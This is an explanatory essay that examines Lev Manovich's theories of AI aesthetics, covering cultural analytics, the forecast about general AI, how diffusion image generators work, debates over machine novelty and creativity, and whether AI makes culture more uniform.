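# Lev Manovich on AI aesthetics and machine-made culture

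## Who is Lev Manovich, and what did he say about AI in 2018?

Lev Manovich is a theorist of digital culture and an artist who works with computers. Born in Moscow in 1960, he studied painting, architecture and programming there, moved to New York in 1981, and worked in 3D computer animation before earning a doctorate in visual and cultural studies at the University of Rochester in 1993. He now teaches at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. Since 2017 he has written a good deal about what he calls cultural AI, which selects, targets, edits or makes cultural works. His main texts on the subject are a short book, *AI Aesthetics* (2018), and a longer one, *Artificial Aesthetics* (2024). He and the philosopher Emanuele Arielli wrote its chapters separately and put them online one at a time from December 2021.

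### New media, software and selfies

Manovich made his name with *The Language of New Media* (2001), a theory of digital media that draws on film theory, art history and computer science. Public Seminar's *On Manovich* (2015) credits him with the standard text on the subject. Some of his later thinking about AI already appears in *Principles of New Media (1)* (2000). He argues there that digital works consist of numbers and of separate parts (pixels, clips, scripts) that keep their identity when combined, so software can take over some of the making. He distinguishes two kinds of automation. "Low-level" automation uses templates and simple algorithms, as when Photoshop removes noise from a scan. "High-level" automation requires a computer that understands, to some degree, the meaning of what it is making, and in 2000 it was mostly confined to research laboratories. In Mediamatic's *4. Variability*,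 he argues that it also follows that a digital work need not exist as one fixed original, since a computer can assemble a different version for each viewer.

In 2013 he published *Software Takes Command*, a study of programs such as Photoshop and After Effects, in which he asks whether it still makes sense to speak of separate mediums. By then he was also using computation and visualisation to study large collections of cultural works, an approach he had named cultural analytics in 2007. People post far more pictures than any critic can look at, and averaging them loses the differences between individual pictures. So his lab puts thousands of images on a single screen, sorts them by measured properties such as colour or composition, and looks for patterns by eye.

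The best-known result is *Selfiecity*, a comparison of Instagram self-portraits by Manovich, Stefaner and colleagues (2014). It covered Bangkok, Berlin, Moscow, New York and São Paulo during one week of December 2013, and the team added London in 2015. For the first five cities, they drew 120,000 photos at random from about 656,000 and paid online workers to mark those that showed a single selfie. More experienced workers then guessed each person's age and gender, face-analysis software estimated expression, and team members checked the photos. That left 640 selfies per city, or 3,840 with London. On the project's site, Selfiecity, the team reports that only 3–5% of the images were selfies. Bangkok had the highest average smile score (0.68) and Moscow the lowest (0.53). Women tilted their heads by 12.3 degrees on average and men by 8.2, while women in São Paulo averaged 16.9. When a reporter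 from National Geographic (2014) asked why the cities differed, Manovich answered, "Your interpretation is as good as mine." The method finds patterns but does not explain them, a limitation similar to one he criticises in trained models.

### From automating thought to automating aesthetic decisions

His writing on AI assumes some idea of how a trained model works. Programmers write the rules for ordinary software, but in supervised machine learning they supply labeled examples instead, such as thousands of photos marked "face" or "food". The model is in effect a large formula with adjustable numbers. It guesses a label for each photo, and the training procedure compares the guess with the supplied label and adjusts the numbers to make the next guess slightly more accurate. After enough rounds, the model can label photos it has never processed, although nobody has written rules for recognizing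 a face.

A recommendation system is software that predicts what a person will like and chooses what to show them. It typically works from records of what the person watched, skipped or bought, and what people with similar records chose next.

Manovich first made his case about such software in *Automating Aesthetics* (2017), an article for the art magazine *Flash Art*. He expanded it into *AI Aesthetics*, which Strelka Press in Moscow published in December 2018. He argues that the founders of AI in the 1950s and 1960s wanted to automate thinking (playing chess, solving mathematical problems, recognising objects), and that AI had since begun to automate aesthetic decisions as well. These are choices about how something looks, sounds or feels, made while creating, editing, selecting or enjoying a work. He does not count greater scale alone as such a change. A search engine that indexes billions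 of pages does what no person could, which he calls "super-cognition", but it still belongs to the original programme of automating thinking, whereas a phone that retouches a portrait to fit the norms of good photography automates aesthetic decisions. Much of the book is about whether this automation makes culture more uniform. He also briefly discusses what people would do if machines made all the art.

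He also describes the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task "AI" once computers do it reliably. Phone keyboards adapt to their owners' typing and map apps route around traffic, but hardly anyone calls either of them AI. He says the field always seems to be failing because people count only the unsolved problems as part of it. The AI effect also supports his thesis, since an automatic photo filter is the kind of tool people no longer think of as AI, and anyone looking only for robot painters would have missed most of the AI in culture.

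Manovich sorts what he found in 2018 into four uses:

- Selecting from a larger collection. Yelp's software picks the photos that best illustrate each business it lists.
- Targeting. Advertising systems choose which ad to show, to whom and when.
- Assisting someone who is creating or editing. Huawei's Mate 10 phone classified the scene in front of the lens and set the camera accordingly before its owner took the picture.
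- Creating autonomously. Software composed music in a given style and wrote sports and business news.

He offers this as one possible taxonomy, and the boundaries between its categories aren't sharp. For instance, he lists automatic email replies under autonomous creation, but a few pages later he explains that Google's staff had compiled the suggested replies by hand. The software only chose among them, which is a form of selection, because a single bad sentence could have embarrassed the company. He knew that there was little in the autonomous category in 2018. He reserves the phrase "AI-driven culture" for a time when machines make finished works from beginning to end and people release them without checking, and he adds that "we are not there yet".

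### Why some genres forgive a machine

In the book's most developed argument, Manovich tries to explain why machines did well at some kinds of art and badly at others. He finds it logical but too simple to say that software can in principle take over any field with explicit rules or regular patterns, such as TV drama, romance novels or food photography. Artists had been getting fine results from algorithms since the 1960s, but mostly in abstract work, like Manfred Mohr's geometric images or John Whitney's animation *Arabesque*. Works about people came out worse. When Google Photos and Facebook built slideshows from their users' pictures, viewers could tell at once that the computer did not understand what it was putting together. Manovich preferred the images from DeepDream, a neural network that Google engineers introduced in 2015, because viewers took them for modern art, where they expect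 oddity, and not because DeepDream was the better AI. A photo story about a trip has conventions about what to include and when, so viewers notice every breach.

His own evidence is *Soft Cinema* (2005), three films he made with the artist Andreas Kratky, which software edits as they play. *On Soft Cinema* (2008) explains that ten parameters describe each video clip, including where he or Kratky shot it, its brightness and how the camera moves. Starting from one clip, the program searches the database for others that resemble it on some of these parameters. It arranges one to six clips on a grid while a voice tells a story that the pictures do not directly illustrate, though audiences still found connections between the two. Manovich writes in the 2018 book that "mistakes were not possible in principle" because the clips were never supposed to match the words.

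If nothing can count as a mistake, though, the films are poor evidence of the computer's skill. Viewers made the connections between clips, and the two artists had filled each database with clips that already shared subjects and a look. Manovich also left less of the work to the computer in *Mission to Earth*, the story of an alien immigrant called Inga, than in *Texas*. That fits his argument, since the film with the more definite story got more human editing.

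The trailer that IBM's Watson system helped to make for the horror film *Morgan* in 2016 is at the strict end. The press called it the first AI-made trailer. In IBM's own, more modest account, *First 'cognitive movie trailer' developed by IBM Watson* (Zimmerman, 2016), the system could select moments, "but it's not an editor". It proposed ten. A filmmaker on IBM's staff put them in order and added music and title cards, and the team dropped one scene that did not fit the story. *Harnessing A.I. for Augmenting Creativity*, by Smith, Joshi and colleagues, is the research team's account. A trailer has to introduce the characters and their problem without giving away the ending, but the team did not deliberately teach the system that structure. To avoid spoilers, they let it choose only from the first 80% of the film.

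The machine picked scenes by mood, and a person put them in order. This is what we would expect from Manovich's argument, but it doesn't prove that the machine would have ordered them badly, because nobody tested that. The team's audience test doesn't settle this either, because a person had edited the IBM trailer that viewers judged. Half of the 50 people who saw that trailer thought AI had played a part in it, as did 54% of another 50 who saw the studio's official one. Smith and colleagues concluded that the AI trailer looked just as human-made.

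Manovich had made nearly the opposite observation in *Principles of New Media (1)*. He wrote that characters in computer games seemed intelligent because strict rules stopped players from testing them. An opponent in a martial arts game cannot hold a conversation, but the game gives players no chance to start one. Strict rules hid what the machine could not do in that case, whereas in 2018 he says they expose it. The two claims are compatible because a game's rules restrict the audience, while the conventions of film restrict the maker and leave the audience free to check every cut.

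Arielli's view is harder to reconcile with Manovich's. In the opening chapter of *Artificial Aesthetics*, from 2021, Arielli argues that clear, recognisable styles are easy for AI because they supply many similar examples to learn from. An artist like Marcel Duchamp is hard, because his works (a urinal, a bottle rack, a large construction in glass) have no common look. The two seem to mean different things by "rules". Arielli means regularities inside a body of work, such as the way Rembrandt lit a face, which a model can extract from pictures alone. Manovich's rules concern whether the parts of a work agree with each other and with what viewers know about life. In 2018, most machines were good at the first kind and bad at the second.

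In October 2026, Manovich showed a clip from Soft Cinema II, the sequel to his Soft Cinema project. Killscreen's *Lev Manovich Details Soft Cinema II, Shares Clip* (2026) describes the new engine, which treats live web code as footage, alongside video, stills and sound, and can run indefinitely without repeating a sequence. The clip plays abstract animations that he coded with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. AI can supply material, but the engine edits it using "explicit algorithms rather than black-box AI models". The software has 113 parameters, and Manovich wants to simplify it before he releases it.

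### A theorist that cannot explain its theory

The preference for explicit rules goes back to a worry in the 2017 article. Manovich suggests that a model trained on many films resembles a film historian, since both find what a large number of works have in common. But the historian then writes the findings down. *The Classical Hollywood Cinema*, a standard textbook, describes how a typical Hollywood film uses the techniques of the medium. A neural network might sort films into "classical Hollywood" and "other" quite accurately without showing anyone how it does so. In 2017 he wrote that "we have no idea" how the computer decides. A year later he had softened this to "often we don't know" and mentioned the computer scientists who were trying to make such models more transparent. He also doubted that companies would share what their systems had learned, even if it could be put into words.

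The *Morgan* trailer is Manovich's example of a machine acting as a theorist, but he gets some of it wrong. He says IBM used a hundred horror films, but it used a hundred horror trailers. He also presents it as supervised learning, although nobody labelled which scenes were good. According to Smith and colleagues, existing classifiers first scored each scene for emotion and setting. The team then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few directions along which a set of data varies most, and kept three of them. To interpret these, they watched and listened to the scenes that scored highest on each, and decided that they were, roughly, scary, tender and suspenseful moments.

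This partly supports the worry, since the words came from people, not the model. But people can get around it by looking at what the model picks out and describing that. With three directions, this took some watching and listening. A deep neural network has vastly more, so the descriptions are less certain. The contrast with human experts is also a bit too neat. Manovich has identified the difference between a trained model and a textbook, but a connoisseur who can spot a forgery without being able to say how is in much the same position as the network. Selfiecity, too, gave its readers head tilts and smile scores without explaining why they differed.

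### The forecast about general AI

Manovich's boldest claim is that satisfying and plausible computer-generated works about human life "may only become possible after sufficient progress" in artificial general intelligence, or AGI. By this he means that a computer would need approximately the same knowledge of the world as an adult. Such works are the "high-level" automation he described in 2000, now made conditional on progress in AGI. He qualified the claim by adding that genre matters as well as progress in research. He thought it likely that AI would gradually learn the strict genres too, including conversation, where people notice immediately if a gesture does not fit the words.

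Some evidence against Manovich's claim existed before he made it. In 2016 a team trained an algorithm on Rembrandt's 346 known paintings and used it to produce a new portrait, which Arielli describes in *Artificial Aesthetics* as uncannily like the real thing. A portrait is a work about a human being, and a program trained only on paintings lacks an adult's knowledge. Generators have since gone much further. From 2022 DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turned a written sentence into a plausible picture of people doing something in a recognisable place. ChatGPT, released the same year, wrote stories and kept up long conversations. In 2025 Google's video model Veo 3 produced short clips of people whose lips and gestures match their speech.

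Manovich's forecast was wrong for still pictures, even by his own definition. Stable Diffusion had learned from captioned images and could not have answered a simple question about the scenes it drew, yet it drew them plausibly, or nearly so. People immediately spotted the malformed hands in its pictures, which are a small example of his point about strict forms.

The forecast about stories and conversation is harder to judge. Language models contain wide knowledge of the world, including more facts than any one adult knows. If that is the knowledge he had in mind, the forecast holds up fairly well, because the knowledge and the plausible stories arrived in the same systems. But if "general AI" means a machine that can do nearly everything a capable adult can do, the stories came first, since the ChatGPT of 2022 wrote passable ones while failing at many tasks adults find easy. The phrase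 "sufficient progress" is vague enough to fit either reading.

Manovich seems to have underestimated how much a program can do using the regularities in a great many pictures and sentences, without anything like an adult's experience. This approach works best where few parts have to agree, as in a single image. His demand for knowledge of the world is much more reasonable for a long narrative film, where each shot has to be consistent with everything before it.

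## What is a generated image, and can it be new?

Manovich was partway through a book when image generators reached the public. He and Arielli had begun *Artificial Aesthetics* in the summer of 2019 and exchanged messages and drafts for more than two years before releasing anything. Because generative AI (models that learn from existing works and produce new text, images, sound or video) was changing quickly, they released each chapter as it was finished, the first on 15 December 2021 and the last on 27 September 2024. They then edited all nine chapters and posted them as a single file in January 2025. Parts of the book became dated while they were writing it. Arielli opened his March 2022 chapter with a paragraph by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to surprise readers. In the edited version, he remarks that less than a year later readers would hardly react to it.

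Manovich sets out his theory of the generated image in chapters 5 and 7, which he released after he had begun using the image generator Midjourney almost daily in August 2022. He has published chapter 5 three times. The first version was Manovich (2023), *Seven Arguments about AI Images and Generative Media*, which he revised in 2024 for the final book. The Italian journal *Aesthetica Preprint* then published Manovich (2026) under the 2023 title. Apart from an abstract and a list of references, this article reprints the 2023 text almost word for word, so its arguments are his views of 2023. In it he still describes his experience as running from the middle of 2022 to early 2023, and still promises more in "the next chapters". In 2023 he suspected that some artists' style and content could not be separated, and called this an initial observation. By 2024 he doubted that anyone could neatly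 separate the two, but the 2026 article keeps the 2023 wording.

### From a caption to a picture

Stable Diffusion is the easiest generator to describe, because its makers published the method and the model. Midjourney has not published its method, though most people assume it works similarly.

1. The developers collect pictures from the web along with the text that accompanied them. Stable Diffusion's came from a collection of more than five billion.
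2. One network turns each caption into a set of numbers, so that captions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second network shrinks each picture to a small grid with about a forty-eighth as many numbers as the original, from which it can rebuild the picture almost perfectly.
3. The training program mixes random noise into a shrunken picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. A third network receives the noisy grid and the caption, and estimates what noise the program added.
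4. As in supervised learning, the program knows the right answer and uses the error to correct the third network. It does this with one picture after another, a huge number of times.
5. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise again, now with the user's prompt in place of a caption, and the generator removes part of it. After twenty to fifty rounds, the second network expands the grid to full size.

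In the last step, the network treats the noise as if it were a damaged picture with that caption, and its repeated corrections produce a picture even though none was hidden under the noise. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

Generators of this kind usually also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. In each round the network makes one estimate with the prompt (p) and one without it (u), and the generator uses u + s × (p − u), where s is an adjustable setting. When s is 1, the result is the prompted estimate. A common value in Stable Diffusion is about 7, which pushes the picture much harder towards whatever the prompt makes more likely. Some later generators instead build a picture piece by piece, the way a language model builds a sentence.

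In 2022 Manovich asked Midjourney for a "giant future 1965 modern airport in Siberia made from water and ice", painted by Hieronymus Bosch on a large wood panel in bright pastels. He also specified a lens. Bosch died in 1516, painters do not paint with camera lenses, and a future 1965 is a contradiction. The generator still produces an image because each phrase shifts the estimates, and no step checks whether the phrases make sense together.

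### Predicting, translating, recombining

Manovich places generated images last in a five-stage history of image-making. People drew by hand, then drew with optical aids such as the camera lucida, then recorded scenes with cameras, then simulated them with 3D computer graphics. In the fifth stage, generative AI, a computer predicts pictures from other pictures. He means "predicts" literally, since researchers use the word themselves, and he suggests calling the results "predictive media".

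The word "prediction" describes the training better than it describes the finished image of the airport. During training, an estimate can be wrong because it can be compared with the noise the program added. The finished airport has no true picture to match, so it can't be wrong in the same way. Still, the word identifies something that the older methods lack. A photographer needs an icy runway, and a 3D artist has to decide how thick the ice is and how light passes through it. Midjourney's only link to ice, runways or Bosch is through existing pictures and their captions. The slogan "from representation to prediction", which became the chapter's title in the final book, overstates the break, because a generated image of an airport still represents an airport. Manovich seems to accept this when he compares AI with "other representational methods".

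He also describes generation as translation between media, and puts "translation" in quotation marks because the media don't correspond one to one. People have long filmed novels, illustrated texts and written poems about paintings, which took skill and knowledge of both media. Now anyone who can write a sentence can get a picture from it. But the thirty-word airport prompt doesn't specify how many planes there are, where the light comes from or whether any people are present. A director filming a novel decides such details for reasons, while in Midjourney they depend on the starting noise and the training data. Manovich does not expect machines to match Peter Brook's stagings of *Hamlet* or Oskar Fischinger's abstract films, and would be content with tools that give artists ideas and let them try many variations.

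His historical argument concerns where the material comes from. In 1998 he wrote about "database art", which artists make from collections of existing things, and he now treats generated images as its continuation. He thinks that whenever a mass of cultural material becomes easy to get at, artists make new art out of it:

- Newspapers and magazines filled up with pictures and large headlines in the early twentieth century, and Braque and Picasso stuck pieces of newspaper onto their paintings.
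- Slide libraries and film archives put all periods side by side, and postmodern artists began quoting from them.
- The web grew, and in 1998 Mark Napier's *Shredder 1.0* mixed up the text, images and code of existing websites.

This is plausible, but loose. Manovich picks the cases that fit, and he concedes that postmodernism has many other possible explanations. There is also a physical difference, which he recognises. Someone could peel Picasso's newspaper off the canvas, whereas the airport normally contains no piece of any Bosch. (Generators do sometimes reproduce a picture almost exactly if it appeared many times in the training data.)

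In *Separate and Reassemble*, the first version of chapter 7, Manovich (2024) puts the same idea in terms of the web. He counts generative AI as the fourth response to the huge amount of material people have put online since 1993, after search engines, data visualisation and data science. The first three reduce the material to a page of results, a chart or a few statistics. A generator also reduces it during training, but then produces more material.

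Manovich also compares generators with 3D graphics in Chapter 7, this time stressing continuity. He had argued in 1992 that 3D graphics divides the visible world into separate problems of shape, light and movement. None has a general solution, so researchers write one algorithm for cloth, another for smoke and, more recently, one for the iridescent neck feathers of a pigeon. The software then combines the results in a single image. Manovich borrows the phrase "separate and recombine" from William J. Mitchell, a theorist of digital media and cities, and argues that generative AI follows the same logic. A network extracts palettes, lighting effects and compositions from its training pictures and blends them on request. Bosch, ice, pastels and a lens do look like choices from a menu. By September 2024, the reference site Midlibrary listed 391 "artistic techniques" that Midjourney could reliably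 simulate.

But choosing separate words doesn't give the user control over separate parts of the image. In a 3D program, an artist can swap ice for concrete without moving the building, the light or the camera. If Manovich changed "ice" to "concrete" in his prompt, the runway might move too. He found that adding a photographer's name could add people to an empty landscape. He also admits that nobody can extract a neat catalogue of patterns from a large generative network, a complaint he had already made about trained models in 2018. So image generation differs from 3D graphics in more than the "underlying technical implementation," which he says is the only difference.

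Manovich's last idea is compression. The first public Stable Diffusion model was a file of about four gigabytes trained on roughly two billion pictures, or about two bytes per picture, so it cannot have stored them all. Manovich argues that training, like statistics, keeps what is frequent and drops what is rare. Artists also compress, but they can choose to keep particular details. Balzac's characters are social types who are also individuals, and he could spend twenty pages describing a place. Manovich uses averages to show what summaries lose. His first example is wrong, since the numbers from 1 to 8 average 4.5, not 4. His other two sets, (1,2,2,3,5,6,6,7) and (0,0,0,2,6,8,8,8), both average 4 but have little else in common.

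A generator does not return an average, however. The average of all airport pictures would be a grey blur. Arielli gives a better description in chapter 6, where he points out that a program trained on Rembrandt extracts a general pattern from which it can make endless variants, rather than averaging the paintings or cutting them up for a collage. He calls this "Artificial Platonism", because each new picture is like one copy of an ideal Rembrandt. Manovich's view also softened within the year. In March 2024 he wrote that generators can "sometimes" supply enough small, specific details, and in his final text with Arielli, "sometimes" became "often".

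### The case for novelty

AI models learn from existing pictures, but Manovich thinks that their outputs are frequently "genuinely new cultural artifacts with previously unseen content, aesthetics, or styles". He compares a model to "a very conservative artist" who studies in a museum of everything, and argues that modern artists also made new work from existing material. Their manifestos rejected the past, but in practice they rejected only the official art of their own day and reworked other traditions. Van Gogh used Japanese prints, Picasso African sculpture and Malevich Russian icons. The makers of early geometric abstraction used shapes that psychologists were already showing people in experiments on perception.

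His main example is *Unsupervised* (2022), by the artist Refik Anadol's studio. The studio trained a generative adversarial network, an older method than diffusion, on tens of thousands of works from the Museum of Modern Art in New York. In this method, one network makes pictures and another classifies pictures as real or generated, and each improves in response to the other. The animation moves through the network's latent space without anyone typing a prompt. This space is a kind of map on which every point corresponds to a possible picture and neighbouring points give similar ones. Manovich reports that the frames share patterns with the museum's works without looking like any specific painting.

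The comparison with modernism removes an objection, but it doesn't show that the machine's pictures are new in any strong sense. Picasso chose African sculpture partly in reaction to the art around him. A network has nothing to react against, and the museum's curators and Anadol's studio made the choices for *Unsupervised*. The role of human choice is even clearer in Manovich's other example, *Artificial Experiments 1–10* (2023) by Lev Pereulkov. Pereulkov further trained a ready-made Stable Diffusion model on forty paintings by unofficial Soviet artists. He selected paintings that relate in some way to the canvas or the space on it, and wrote the captions himself, with phrases such as "thick strokes" and "red lighting". Manovich says creating this small database was the key to the series. The series is good evidence that an artist can make something new with a generator, but weaker evidence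 that the generator supplies the novelty.

The strongest published objection comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who was not writing about Manovich. In a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, which Spike's *Machina Lucida* quotes, Chiang argues that a painter implicitly makes far more decisions than would fit into a prompt of a few hundred words. Spike calls the argument "careless and unsound", first because it narrows possibilities that nobody yet knows. Pereulkov's series is a more concrete counterexample, since he made most of his decisions outside any prompt. Chiang's point is strong against the Siberian airport image, for which Manovich chose thirty words, a few settings and which result to keep. But the objection concerns how much of a picture its author is responsible for, and a picture can be unlike any earlier one even if the person who asked for it decided very little.

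Manovich notes that most definitions of creativity require something both original and worthwhile, and he thinks nobody can yet estimate how many novel outputs have any value to the wider culture. Millions of users probably keep making the same few kinds of picture and leave most of what the tools could do untried.

### Nothing left to invent?

Chapter 4 fits poorly with this. There Manovich says that the modernist era, from 1870 to 1970, "completely exhausted the possibilities for fundamental visual invention", and he calls the idea that AI could invent new languages of visual art "meaningless". He expects new interfaces and forms of interactivity, but not new kinds of images. *AI and Myths of Creativity* (Manovich, 2022), an earlier and shorter version of the chapter, appeared in *Architectural Design* before most people had tried an image generator. It already includes the claim that "there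 is nothing left to invent", but not the remark about AI. That remark appears in the final book, which Manovich edited after two years of using Midjourney, so it can't be left over from before the generators.

The chapters can be reconciled if AI makes new works in old visual languages, just as people write new sentences in English without inventing grammar. The airport would then be a new picture made from Bosch's manner, modern architecture and photography. This reading accounts for "previously unseen content". It can also account for unseen "styles", if a style is smaller than a language, such as a blend of two painters. This is probably what Manovich means, though he never defines the boundary between a style and a language.

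However, Manovich says the modernists created new visual languages by reworking old art. If, on this reading, AI also reworks old art but produces only new works, it isn't doing what the modernists did, and the comparison supports much less than it seemed to. He would need to explain separately why reworking old art stopped producing new languages around 1970, and he doesn't. His claim that it stopped is also hard to test, because he says the images that software made possible in the 1990s and 2000s, such as pictures of complex networks and particle systems, have "become part of the Modernist legacy". If later inventions can be counted as modernist after the fact, no new kind of image could disprove the claim.

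### Why he wants to drop the question of creativity

Most of chapter 4 is about why people ask whether AI can be creative. Manovich traces the question to the belief that art is the highest form of human creativity, which he argues is recent. The ancient Greeks had no word that matches our "art" or "creator". Their word *techne* meant skilled making by learned rules, and it covered painting and sculpture along with medicine, carpentry and shepherding. Christian writers reserved *creatio* for God's making of the world from nothing, so in their sense humans could not create. In the Renaissance, Alberti, Vasari and Leonardo began to treat art as invention as well as imitation, and in the seventeenth century the Polish poet Maciej Kazimierz Sarbiewski wrote that a poet "creates anew" like God.

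Around 1800, the Romantics completed the change. The painter Caspar David Friedrich declared that the artist's feeling is his law, and people came to see art as the only truly creative activity. Business later took up the idea. In 2002 the urban theorist Richard Florida described a "creative class" that included scientists and engineers as well as artists, about 30% of the American workforce by his count. By the 2010s everyone was expected to be creative, and people wanted computers to help.

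Manovich thinks this history has misdirected AI research. People treat original art as the great test of a machine because they see art as uniquely human. But most of the public, and most AI researchers, also think art means skilful pictures in famous styles. The researchers therefore build systems that imitate Rembrandt, while AI in experimental music or interactive art gets little attention. In Manovich's experience, creative people are no more common in the arts than in other fields. Most artists follow trends and use established techniques, even if these are less explicit than the presets in photo software. He would rather ask what AI can do for art, design and film than ask "Can AI be creative?"

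The history is useful evidence against the view that art has always meant self-expression. It doesn't show that the question is a bad one, because a recent idea can still be a good one. The mathematics of probability, for example, dates only from the seventeenth century, and Manovich's own account of prediction depends on it. He also doesn't entirely give up the idea of creativity. It is usually defined as making something both new and worthwhile, and he applies that definition in chapter 5 when he argues that AI's outputs are new but not necessarily worthwhile.

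Arielli and Manovich (2022), in *AI-aesthetics and the Anthropocentric Myth of Creativity*, write that if mechanical processes could reproduce human creativity, people could abandon the concept or extend it to machines, as the Go champion Lee Sedol did when he called the moves of the program AlphaGo creative. Arielli includes the same passage in his chapter 3, where he also warns that a machine can copy the look of a work without repeating how the artist arrived at it. In the 1960s, a program made imitation Mondrians that viewers preferred to the real ones, but it had not worked its way towards abstraction as Mondrian had.

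In chapter 7, Manovich asks a question he finds more interesting: if training discards rare details, where will the rare details in a new picture come from? This question has the advantage that people can test it by asking generators for unusual things and looking at the results.

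## Does AI make culture more uniform?

In *AI Aesthetics* (2018), written before image generators worked well, Manovich first asked whether handing aesthetic decisions to software must lead to homogenisation, a fall in aesthetic diversity over time. Aesthetic diversity is how much works, or people's choices among works, differ in subject, style and technique. He leaves the question open because almost every tool he looks at could either increase or reduce this diversity.

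Phones and photo apps retouch pictures towards shared norms. The Chinese company Tencent's automatic portrait adjustments included whitening skin, enlarging eyes and thinning faces, and if millions of people use them, their portraits will look more alike. But cameras and apps also keep adding manual controls, many of them free. Manovich's own Fuji camera let him set the grain, the sharpness and the film stock it imitated. Whether photos become more uniform depends on how many people use these controls, and Manovich doesn't estimate that number.

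A company can likewise program a recommendation system to suggest whatever is already popular, or to suggest things a person would never have found. Most people use several systems built in different ways, so Manovich thinks it unwise to assume that they all have the same effect. He also lists causes that have little to do with AI, such as travel, global advertising and the rise of Japan, Korea and China as exporters of culture. These put the same products in every city, but they also make local styles available to everyone. In 2018 he thought AI probably mattered less than these other causes, though he expected its influence to grow.

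Manovich cites two large studies with contrasting results. *The impact of YouTube recommendation system on video views* (Zhou, Gao and Khemmarat, 2010) concluded that YouTube's recommendations increased the overall diversity of what people watched. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) analysed 464,411 songs from 1955 to 2010 and found that transitions between pitches had become more restricted and that the range of timbres (the sound colours of voices and instruments) had narrowed.

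Neither result provides much evidence about AI today, because YouTube has changed its software since 2010, as Manovich warned it might, and most of the songs are older than streaming. Still, popular music became more uniform in some respects without AI, so a similar fall in variety after 2022 would not be enough to show that AI generators caused it.

By March 2025 Manovich no longer treated the question as open. In Domus' *Who shapes beauty today?* (2025), he disputes that algorithms standardise images and says "empirical evidence actually suggests the opposite", but he names no study. He describes a long shift from mid-twentieth-century mass culture to subcultures, then to urban "tribes", and recently to a proliferation of "aesthetics". In the same article the net artist Vuk Ćosić warns that algorithms may be producing increasingly similar content. Manovich's history is plausible, but it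 covers only how many kinds of picture exist, not how many people make or look at each kind. Hundreds of small online aesthetics could exist while most people post the same few things.

### Diversity of what?

Manovich himself had drawn this distinction in 2018, between the diversity of works and the diversity of choices. Fashion designers may offer a huge range of clothes while people around the world buy only a narrow part of it. Or people may mix garments into outfits that no designer offers, which makes their choices more diverse than the products.

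Manovich calls for formal measures of diversity but doesn't supply one. Ecologists often use the effective number of species, which works equally well for styles. If pᵢ is the share of style i, the Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the effective number of styles is e^H. For example (not one of Manovich's), if shops sell ten styles of jacket in equal quantities, each share is 0.1, so H = ln 10 and the effective number is 10.

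Now suppose 82% of buyers choose one style and 2% choose each of the other nine. Then H = −(0.82 ln 0.82 + 9 × 0.02 ln 0.02), which is about 0.163 + 0.704 = 0.867, and e^0.867 is about 2.4. The shops still offer ten styles, but buyers' choices are only as varied as if they were split evenly among 2.4 styles.

Manovich also distinguishes global from local diversity. The culture of one town may look homogeneous compared with everything available worldwide, but its small differences look large up close. Global and local diversity can move in opposite directions. If every city acquires the same twenty kinds of café, each city may become more varied while the differences between cities disappear.

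The last distinction is between the analyst's view and the participant's. A biologist can count the species in a forest without considering the animals' point of view, but people in a culture have their own sense of what is unusual. Manovich's example is Seoul, where most people wear grey, white and black, so an outfit in several saturated colours stands out. The same outfit would pass unnoticed in many Western cities, although a computer measuring colour would score it the same in both places.

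Any single measure leaves a lot out. Ten cuts of grey jacket have the same effective number as ten garments with nothing in common. Manovich objects to statistical summaries of culture in general for a similar reason. One of his examples is a paper by Bakhshi, Shamma and colleagues (2015). *Why We Filter Our Photos and How It Impacts Engagement* found that filtered Instagram photos were 21% more likely to get views and 45% more likely to get comments, but many filtered photos in the sample got no such benefit. A statistical model treats these exceptions as error, whereas Manovich thinks students of culture should study them too. He makes the same complaint about traditional criticism, which also describes what the works of a period share and ignores the rest.

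Manovich ultimately hopes that cultural analytics can map the differences between individual works without categories, though he admits that this may be utopian and that nobody can compare anything without some reduction. This second admission matters more than he seems to realise, because asking whether culture is becoming more uniform means comparing one year with another, which requires a summary of each. A viewer can see things in a wall of a million pictures that a number leaves out, but someone comparing walls from two different years still has to decide which is more varied.

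### Why generated images look alike

Manovich is much firmer about generators in chapter 5 of his book with Arielli, where he says they frequently produce media "more stereotypical or idealized than what we intend". This is compatible with his optimism in Domus, where he discusses platforms and the full range of what people post. A single tool can give conventional results while the culture becomes more varied for other reasons.

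Each image tool has a default look, which Midjourney's developers call its "house style". It appears when someone types a short prompt such as "morning sky". When Manovich asked for rare and unfamiliar things between 2022 and 2024, the quality fell, the tool replaced what he wanted with something more common, or both. Lower quality meant mistakes and a scene that didn't hold together, while replacement alone gave a coherent, well-composed cliché. He thinks the replacements are often too subtle to notice without long observation or a computer analysis of many pictures.

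In his best test, in the autumn of 2022, he tried to use Stable Diffusion to make a new version of a pen drawing he had made in 1981. He also tried to extend his drawings or redraw parts of them with image tools, and got generic objects or images that were ambiguous but dull. He claims only that the drawings are uncommon enough for a model to have learned little about them, not that they are unique.

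Another of his examples is weaker. He presents a Midjourney portrait of two Russian high-school students as unintended idealisation, but his prompt included "clear skin" and "very soft studio light".

Manovich attributes stereotyped AI images to training, which keeps what is frequent and drops what is rare. This explains why rare things come out badly, but not why the results would be more stereotyped than the training pictures. A generator that matched its training data perfectly would produce rare and common things as often as they appear in the data, so other causes must contribute. The setting that exaggerates a prompt's influence makes images match the words more closely but reduces their variety. Developers have also used models that predict people's ratings to pick the more attractive training pictures. Companies could change both of these practices, so the problem may be less fundamental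 than Manovich thought in 2024, when he expected no quick solution.

Manovich notes that by 2024 AI image tools had stopped drawing malformed hands, though they still struggled with scenes of dozens of detailed figures. Their progress with hands is little evidence of how they handle rare subjects, because hands were difficult to draw but are common in the training pictures.

Generators also don't cleanly separate subject from style. Manovich gave Midjourney 148 nearly identical prompts, each naming a different photographer. The prompts described an empty landscape with some buildings, a road and electric poles. Some names had no effect on contrast, perspective or atmosphere. Others changed the content, adding figures in poses from the photographer's famous photographs or moving the scene to the period when the photographer took them. He doesn't mention holding the starting noise fixed, so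 chance may account for some of the changes, though probably not for the characteristic poses.

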